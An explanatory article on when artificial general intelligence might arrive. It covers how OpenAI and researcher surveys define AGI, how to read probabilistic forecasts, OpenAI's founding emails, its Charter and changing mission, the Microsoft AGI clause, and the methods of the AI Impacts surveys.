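# When artificial general intelligence might arrive: OpenAI's founding goal, the forecasts, and technologists' hopes and fears

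## What counts as AGI and what a forecast of it says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, does only one kind of job. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, don't fit either description well. A single model can write software, draft a contract and work on a mathematical proof, but its abilities are uneven. Experts disagree about whether any present system counts as AGI, and they disagree even more about when one will.

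Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast the technology is moving, but a surprising amount comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things.

### The definitions

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, the company described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The test is therefore paid work, which the machine must do largely on its own. The definition sets no condition on price and does not require a robot body. It also doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by hours worked, wages or number of occupations. Those measures could give different answers in the same year, and the Charter doesn't specify who would choose among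 them.

In a later essay, published after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI used a looser phrase, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which no longer mentions paid work. The essay also describes the first AGI as just a point along a continuum of intelligence. If that is right, people should not expect AGI to arrive suddenly.

Surveys of researchers use stricter wording. AI Impacts, a research project that polls people who publish at leading AI conferences, uses two terms from the report on its first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply" than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors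 on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal report on the 2023 survey, the instructions for both terms told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The words "every" and "more cheaply" make this standard very hard to meet. But the survey's definitions are in one respect easier to meet than the name AGI suggests, because both refer to "machines" in the plural. A thousand specialised devices that together covered every task would count, even if none of them was general.

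Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets the bar at the full range of human cognitive abilities, with no economic test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2025 attempt to measure something close to this. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors split general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with serious gaps in long-term memory, but newer models have come out since.

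The RAND review is a useful overview of the literature, but language models drafted most of its text, as Sarma and colleagues disclose, and some of its definitions are inaccurate. One passage defines HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

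### One imagined machine

Suppose a company builds a system that does desk work, including accounts, legal research, programming and management memos, better than the people who do it now, and without supervision. The system has no robot body and costs three times as much as the employee it would replace. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labour notes that some researchers predict "drop-in remote workers" of roughly this kind. Would such a system count as AGI?

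| Definition | Does the machine qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (the Charter) | Probably | Whether desk work adds up to "most" |
| Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI's later phrase) | Yes, on an ordinary reading | Neither price nor a body matters |
| HLMI | No | It cannot wire a house, and it costs too much |
| FAOL | No | It cannot replace an electrician or a surgeon, and it costs too much |
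| Full range of human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Unclear | Whether it also has abilities that office work rarely calls on |

A machine that fails the survey definitions because it costs too much might meet them sooner than one that fails because it has no body. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed score, across five benchmarks, has fallen roughly 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a machine that costs three times as much as an employee would match the employee's cost in a little over five months, though the cost of doing whole jobs may fall more slowly than the cost of passing benchmarks. For physical work, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that a machine would be able to install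 the wiring in a new home within 17 years.

The survey respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two ought to arrive at about the same time, since jobs consist of tasks. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two forecasts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later round of the survey.

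Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to differences in the questionnaire. People in the FAOL group first had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs makes full automation look harder. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add two guesses. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have taken FAOL to mean machines actually replacing workers, despite the instructions. These explanations don't settle which date is better, but a quoted date is close to useless without the question respondents were asked.

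### Existing, in use, and felt

People who share a definition of AGI can still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products and workplaces widely use it; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. The imagined desk machine might run in its maker's offices for a year before anyone could buy it, and customers might then need another decade to reorganise around it.

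No one knows how long the delays would be. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison slightly favors software, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. But it shows that delays can be long enough for a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 to both be right.

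HLMI and FAOL are both defined by capability. FAOL can be reached slightly before the capability exists, because its definition requires only that the machines *could* be built. The RAND review also gets this wrong, describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment. The mistake is easy to make, and if the preprint's guess is correct, some of the researchers who answered the survey made it too.

Some forecasters instead prefer the term "transformative AI", which covers AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term defines AI by its effect, so a highly capable system that never left the laboratory and changed nothing outside it would not count. AGI does not have to come before large effects, and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI.

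These distinctions can affect the policies people recommend. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames in 2024, participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### How to read a date

A careful forecaster of AGI thinks in terms of a probability that starts low and grows as the years pass, though newspapers tend to quote a single year. The AI Impacts survey questionnaire (2022) collected such probabilities in two ways. Some respondents filled in the number of years until there would be a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that the event had happened. Others were given the years and filled in the probabilities.

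The forecaster's 50% year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never. The 50% year is easy to misread as the year in which the forecaster expects AGI.

Groups need one more step. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard lopsided curve with a long tail towards the future, to each person's three answers, and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival by year t, the group's forecast for n people is

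F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the group's 50% year is the t at which F(t) reaches one half. Imagine three researchers who give HLMI by 2047 a 95%, a 50% and a 5% chance. The average is 50%, so the group's 50% year is 2047, although two of the three would disown that date. The method has another quirk. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% in the end, so it has no room for a researcher who thinks HLMI will never happen.

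Other groups report the median forecaster's answer instead of the average curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

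Giving a single year also hides how widely the probability is spread across years. The combined HLMI forecast from 2023 gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Somebody drafting emergency plans may care more about the 10%. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that does not refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. The chance of arrival by 2047 would then be (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 44%, so the 50% year would move later even if no forecaster had revised their original estimates.

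Some forecasts also depend on conditions. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast does not cover a future with a great war or a collapse of research funding. The FAOL question had no such instruction. Some forecasting panels give a date that holds only if AGI arrives this century. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, an even chance that it comes by 2060. The overall probability of AGI by 2060 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so a headline that gives 2060 as the 50% year overstates the forecaster's probability by 20 percentage points.

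In its Charter, OpenAI made a promise that depends on a forecast of this kind. It will stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means that someone's 50% year for that project has to fall within two years. The Charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts.

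### "AGI 2027."

A forecast that nobody can score is hard to learn from, and a prominent one appeared this month in Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*. The report is an annual review edited by Nathan Benaich, the founder of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Each edition includes predictions for the year ahead, and the 2026 edition has nine, listed in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). One reads only "AGI 2027." The other eight are full sentences about events that someone could check, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule for purchases by AI agents.

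The page gives no definition of AGI and no probability, and it doesn't specify whether AGI has to exist in a laboratory, be on sale or have changed the economy. Benaich's launch essay discusses three of the nine predictions, but not this one. He discloses that he invests in the field. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to fix the terms in advance, particularly as the report's own team grades the predictions. The team has had trouble grading a prediction before. In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives appearing. A year later it marked the prediction a partial success and added that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

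By contrast, the question about eight-hour software tasks has a named benchmark, a success rate and a date, so even opponents could agree on the answer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the industry's claims, predicted the opposite in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. If the imagined desk machine went on the market in June 2027, both Benaich and Marcus could fairly claim to be right. Benaich could cite OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans", while Marcus could cite the survey standard, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply.

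## Whether AGI was OpenAI's founding goal

People use OpenAI's phrases in so many arguments about AGI partly because they believe the company exists to build it. The News' *Why did OpenAI remove one crucial word from its mission statement?* gives the usual account that OpenAI started in 2015 with a mission to create AGI for the public good. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* also calls AGI the founding mission, but cites a "founding 2018 charter", which OpenAI published more than two years after its launch.

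OpenAI's founders wanted to build a general AI, as the usual account says, and were writing to each other about it six months before the launch. But contrary to that account, their public announcement named a vaguer goal, and the company adopted and defined the term AGI only later. None of the founding texts gives a date for achieving it.

### The announcement of December 2015

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its goal was "to advance digital intelligence" in whatever way would most benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. The co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who was running the startup investor Y Combinator at the time. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, signed the announcement. Backers had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny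 fraction of that over the next few years.

The announcement contains neither "artificial general intelligence" nor "AGI". The nearest phrase is "human-level AI", which occurs twice, once about how much good or harm it could do and once about when it might come. Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that AI would "in the extreme case" reach "human performance on virtually every intellectual task", which is as good a description of AGI as most later definitions.

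They discussed human-level AI but didn't write that OpenAI meant to build it. They argued that when it came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests, and said OpenAI hoped to become one. A laboratory could fill that role even if someone else built the system.

Brockman and Sutskever declined to guess when human-level AI would arrive. They called it "hard to predict" because the field had both fallen short of expectations and exceeded them. Early researchers had expected that a program able to play chess would teach them how to build human-level intelligence, but the result was a program that searched through a huge number of moves. Then deep learning, which researchers had explored for decades, suddenly began to do very well at image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

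The wording on OpenAI's website now differs from the original in at least one place. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the sentence on OpenAI's site ends "as possible". The copies don't show when or why "safely" was removed, but without it the sentence no longer makes safety a limit on how widely to spread the technology.

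### What the founders told each other

Altman was blunter in private. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he wrote, "The mission would be to create the first general AI", and proposed using it for individual empowerment. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

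*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange among messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* separately transcribes the June message from public records.

Brockman, another founder, gave much the same account long before anyone sued. In *My path to OpenAI*, written about a year after he left the payments company Stripe, he recalls asking Altman in June 2015 what the new laboratory was for. Altman answered, "To build safe human-level AI". Brockman decided on the spot that he wanted Altman as a partner, because very few people would have had the audacity to try it openly. About a month later Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park. The guest list included Musk, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic. They discussed how far off human-level AI seemed, but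 Brockman doesn't record what anyone said.

Why, then, did the announcement speak of "digital intelligence"? The emails show where the phrase came from but not the reason for it. Three days before the launch Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs that already contained it, and Altman kept it in his rewrite. Musk's stated concern was recruitment. The whole point of the release, he wrote, was to attract top talent. (His draft warned readers that the pay was low. In the published version, it is the work that is difficult.)

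The founders may have feared that promising to build the first general AI would put off serious researchers. This is a guess, and Brockman had told Musk in November that he would be comfortable with a stronger message.

The public text also promised more openness than the private plan. OpenAI announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Sutskever wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup". In the same email, Sutskever explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

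### From building AGI to making sure it benefits everyone

Within the next two years, OpenAI put the private goal on its website. On its mission page, it described its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. It expected the first AGIs to matter more than all the AI that came before them. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, kept a copy of the page.

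The page is undated, but it mentions a full-time staff of 60. Sutskever put the headcount at 55 in July 2017 and hoped for 80 by the following January, so the page probably dates from the second half of 2017. It fits the popular story better than any other public text, but it is about two years too late to be a founding document.

In the Charter of April 2018, OpenAI changed the goal to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The company would still try to build AGI itself, but it would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to reach that outcome. Unlike a goal of building the first AGI, this one could be met even if a rival got there first, and OpenAI might even do better by helping the rival.

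The Charter is no more specific about dates than the announcement was. "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain", OpenAI wrote. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post about the launch of OpenAI's for-profit arm, Brockman and Sutskever argued that the steady progress of deep learning since 2012 had made AGI worth serious thought, but admitted that they could not easily tell how far away it was.

In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI researcher, divide OpenAI's history into phases, the first of which "was about doing research toward AGI". Given the 2015 emails, that fairly describes what the founders were trying to do.

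### The promise to stop competing

The change of goal led to the most unusual passage in the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to help a like-minded, safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stretch before AGI would become a race in which nobody had time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

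That is a high bar. If the chance of success is the same each year, h, then a 50% chance over two years means

(1 − h)² = 0.5

which gives h ≈ 0.29. The rival would need more than a 29% chance of building AGI in each of the next two years.

The threshold also applies to each project separately, so in a close race of the kind that worried OpenAI, no project might meet it even if AGI were probably less than two years away. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but each laboratory's own chance is still well below the typical trigger.

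The condition about shared values narrows the promise further. In 2017 the founders saw Google's DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, as their main rival. In an email to Musk that September, published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". It is hard to imagine them, seven months later, counting DeepMind as a project that shared their values. The promise still put some pressure on OpenAI, because a company that makes it in public can expect awkward questions if it keeps racing. But it left OpenAI plenty of room to decide that the conditions had not been met.

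### The safeguards of 2023 and the restructuring of 2025

Five years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still listed the promise among the arrangements meant to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' earnings, so that they would gain nothing from taking catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. The nonprofit also governed the whole company and could override its commercial interests, even by cancelling its obligations to shareholders. The essay gives no date for AGI. OpenAI wrote that progress could stall and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far.

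The arrangements for shareholders did not last. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026), by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, says that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that it would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, with shares and no cap on profits. In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed this change. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of a new public benefit corporation, a company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'.

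The Foundation still controls the corporation, at least formally. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, objects that the two boards have almost the same members. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors have no seat on the corporation's board. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. He had been on the guest list for the Menlo Park dinner 11 years earlier.

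The missing word in Mint's headline is "safely". An earlier OpenAI tax filing described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, instead has the sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The scholar considers the loss of "safely" a significant shift.

It's weaker evidence of a new goal than it looks, because the replacement is the Charter's mission sentence, which OpenAI had used publicly since 2018 and which never contained the word. (The Charter does promise "safe and beneficial AGI" in the next sentence.) The loss of the phrase about financial return seems more significant, because that phrase dates from the 2015 announcement and was no longer true by the time the filing appeared.

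### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It kept the mission sentence and set out five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The abbreviation AGI occurs twice in it, compared with 12 times in the Charter, which is less than half as long.

In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded for the broadcaster Euronews that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI and more with getting its technology to everybody. As a possible motive, she quoted Altman's personal blog, where he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) similarly described a shift from the dangers of a future AGI to present questions about work and power.

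Word counts can mislead, though. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki used "AGI" six times in one essay and promised everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". OpenAI still had the goal, but AGI had come to sound more like a consumer product.

The promise to stop competing is a clearer case, since Altman's new principles contain no commitment to step aside for anyone. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to make sure that serious safety problems are sufficiently solved before it goes further. He gave no probability or time span for this.

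Desmarais reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside, but OpenAI has not announced that it is withdrawing its promise to do so. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019.

So OpenAI now has both the Charter and the new principles, and it is unclear how much the Charter still counts. On the Charter page, OpenAI describes it as the principles the company uses to carry out its mission, but in its policy agenda of June 2026, it describes its work as guided by the five new principles (OpenAI, 2026). Altman doesn't mention the Charter by name in his text, although he promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He could have settled the matter with one sentence about the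 old promise. Without it, if a rival came close to AGI and quoted the Charter to OpenAI, the company could answer with the newer document.

The company's vocabulary has kept changing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman say their core belief is that AI should maximize human empowerment, and they want limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people.

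### The Microsoft contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison, a programmer who has followed the wording over the years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

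The link between AGI and investors' returns predates the Microsoft deal. In March 2018, weeks before the Charter appeared, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as a go-between, told Musk about Altman's plan. A few large companies would invest, with their return capped at 50 times their stake, if OpenAI got to "some semblance of money-making AGI".

"Most economically valuable work" is too vague for a contract. A 2023 agreement between the companies set a financial test, according to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024 and that Willison quotes at second hand. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in all.

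The desk machine imagined earlier, which does office work better than people but costs three times as much, probably satisfies the Charter. It would fail the profit test, though, because hardly any employer would buy it. A much less capable system could pass if enough people paid for it. The profit test therefore doesn't measure intelligence, though it has the advantage that accountants can apply it.

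Declaring AGI would free OpenAI from commitments that protected Microsoft, so the two companies had opposite interests in the timing. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until then Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through Azure, its cloud service. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed.

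The process lasted exactly two more months. On 27 April, the day after Altman's principles appeared, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement in almost identical words. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause has been dropped, and The Decoder, an AI news site, also reports that it is gone.

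The panel apparently never had a declaration of AGI to check. Whatever its faults, it would have been useful to forecasters, because outsiders would have had to rule on whether AGI existed, with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

### The dates the founders had in mind

The founders wrote more openly about dates in their emails, but the emails are imperfect evidence. OpenAI selected the messages it published in 2024 to answer Musk's claims, and both that selection and the compiled archive contain redactions. Most of the passages about timing also come from people who were asking for money.

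In February 2016, Musk wrote that the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year, and that in two to three years it would probably pass 10%, though it might not pass 50%. He may have meant the chance that DeepMind would succeed by 2018 or 2019, or the chance he expected to give it by then of ever succeeding. He may have deliberately estimated high, since he added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

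Sutskever's reply the same morning was less enthusiastic. He said nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He thought large computing clusters were valuable, but less important than the people who produced the ideas.

By 12 July 2017 he had changed his mind about computers. In an email headed "The business of building AGI", he argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers find it hard to keep a longer experiment in their heads. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four to five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

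He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the algorithm would take two to four more years.

Together, those figures imply that AGI would arrive between mid-2023 and mid-2025 if hardware improved as fast as he thought it could. He believed the hardware to build it would cost less than $10 billion. In the same email he asked for a much larger computing cluster and more staff, and wrote that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which "AGI is born".

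He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. Mid-2025 passed without a verified declaration of AGI, and in February 2026 the two companies were still confirming how they would recognise AGI.

Brockman came closest to giving a deadline. On 31 January 2018, he told Musk that he and Sutskever were able to convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years". He was reporting on fundraising, and he claimed that AGI was possible within ten years and that donors and investors believed it. That is much weaker than naming a year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. In the same message, he wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

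The Charter, published in April, said the timeline to AGI was uncertain. That is compatible with Brockman's statement, since someone can think AGI possible within a decade and still be very unsure when it will come. But the public heard only about the uncertainty, while the people OpenAI was asking for money also heard Brockman's ten-year timeframe, which ends in January 2028.

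## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when they expect advanced AI, in four rounds since 2016 with nearly identical questions. The researchers answered anonymously, whereas OpenAI's founders gave their forecasts to each other and to wealthy people. In the latest round, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2042 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

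The same respondents' aggregate forecast for the full automation of labour (FAOL), which ought to be nearly the same event, was 2098. Both dates also depend on how AI Impacts words its questions and combines the answers.

### Who answers

AI Impacts invites everyone it can find who published in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to take its survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

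AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 round had nearly 1,200 more respondents.

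Nine in ten researchers didn't reply, so critics object that the survey represents only people inclined to answer it. Katja Grace, who leads the project, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. It found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

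Although the response rate is normal, the sample could still be biased. A random tenth of the field would be enough, but people who expect dramatic progress may be more likely to reply than people who find the subject silly.

AI Impacts has done a fair amount to prevent this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to some people but not others. Those offered money replied at a much higher rate, so it then offered $50 to everyone. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

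AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. The response rate was about two-thirds of the average for women and 84% of the average for people who took their first degree in Asia. Respondents in the second group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so correcting for their underrepresentation alone would make the overall forecast slightly earlier. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

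Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents claimed a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She also shows that the median answer on human extinction is the same among respondents who have hardly thought about such machines. The *FAQ* doesn't include the same check on the forecast dates, which would be useful.

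The survey probably also underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges this gap, which arises because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The gap probably makes the survey's forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The academics were more skeptical about explosive growth.

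But adding company researchers in proportion to their numbers might not change much. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the sample, and that they would give HLMI by 2042 an 80% chance while everyone else gives it 50%. The average would rise only to 53%. Getting a much earlier date would require giving company researchers extra weight. They see systems before the public does, which might justify that, but their employers also benefit when investors believe AGI is close. The survey may also already lean towards optimists, as Sarma and colleagues point out, since people who doubt the field's potential are less likely to make a career in it.

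### Two ways of asking

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, name years for given probabilities, and the other half name probabilities for given years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and gives the raw answers.

| What respondents filled in (2023) | Median answer, HLMI | Median answer, FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
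| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

For HLMI, people who named years put the even chance 20 years away. People who named probabilities gave the same 20 years a chance of only 30%, and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The two groups came from the same population, so the difference has to come from the type of blank they were filling in. (The 40 in the HLMI question started as a mistake in an early round. AI Impacts has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.)

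The gap is just as wide after processing. The combined forecast reaches a 50% chance in 17 years for respondents who named years, and in 34 years for those who named probabilities. AI Impacts weights the two equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate. The 2023 headline estimate of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

One guess is that people asked to name a year may imagine AI going well and write down a round number, while people asked to put a probability on a particular year are more likely to think about what could go wrong. Whatever the reason, the difference is so large that it hardly matters whether the answer is 2047 or 2050.

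The wording of the questions is a weaker objection to the trend toward earlier dates, because AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in every round. In 2023 even the longer of the two groups' estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that both groups together had given a year earlier.

### Turning the answers into one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. The curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%.

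The gamma distribution fits poorly, but the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced it with flexible curves that match all three points. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and AI Impacts recorded these answers as 100 million years, which is effectively the same as never.

The method of combining the curves makes a bigger difference. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 5%, the mean is 45% and the median is 40%, so the choice between them hardly matters. If the same three put the chance by 2060 at 99%, 80% and 10%, the mean is 63% but the median is 80%. One respondent who remains doubtful can keep the mean well below the median.

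Adamczewski finds this pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations he plots. The mean, which AI Impacts uses, starts out higher than the median because a few people give high probabilities to early years, but the median overtakes it in later years.

There is also a method that takes extreme answers more seriously. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and takes their geometric mean. For the three answers about 2040, the odds are 9, 0.67 and 0.053, and

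(9 × 0.67 × 0.053)^(1/3) ≈ 0.68

which converts back to a probability of just over 40%. If the doubter had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would drop only from 45% to 43%, and the median would stay at 40%. The odds method would drop to about 15%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the doubter really has grounds for saying one in a thousand. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method to the survey in any case, because many of the fitted curves sit so close to 0% or 100% that they drag the whole result with them.

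Averaging the years themselves is worse because the entries of 100 million years dominate the result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski's own preferred summary takes the median and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| Method (2023 data) | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
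| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year for FAOL. The 2110 is from Adamczewski's comparison.)

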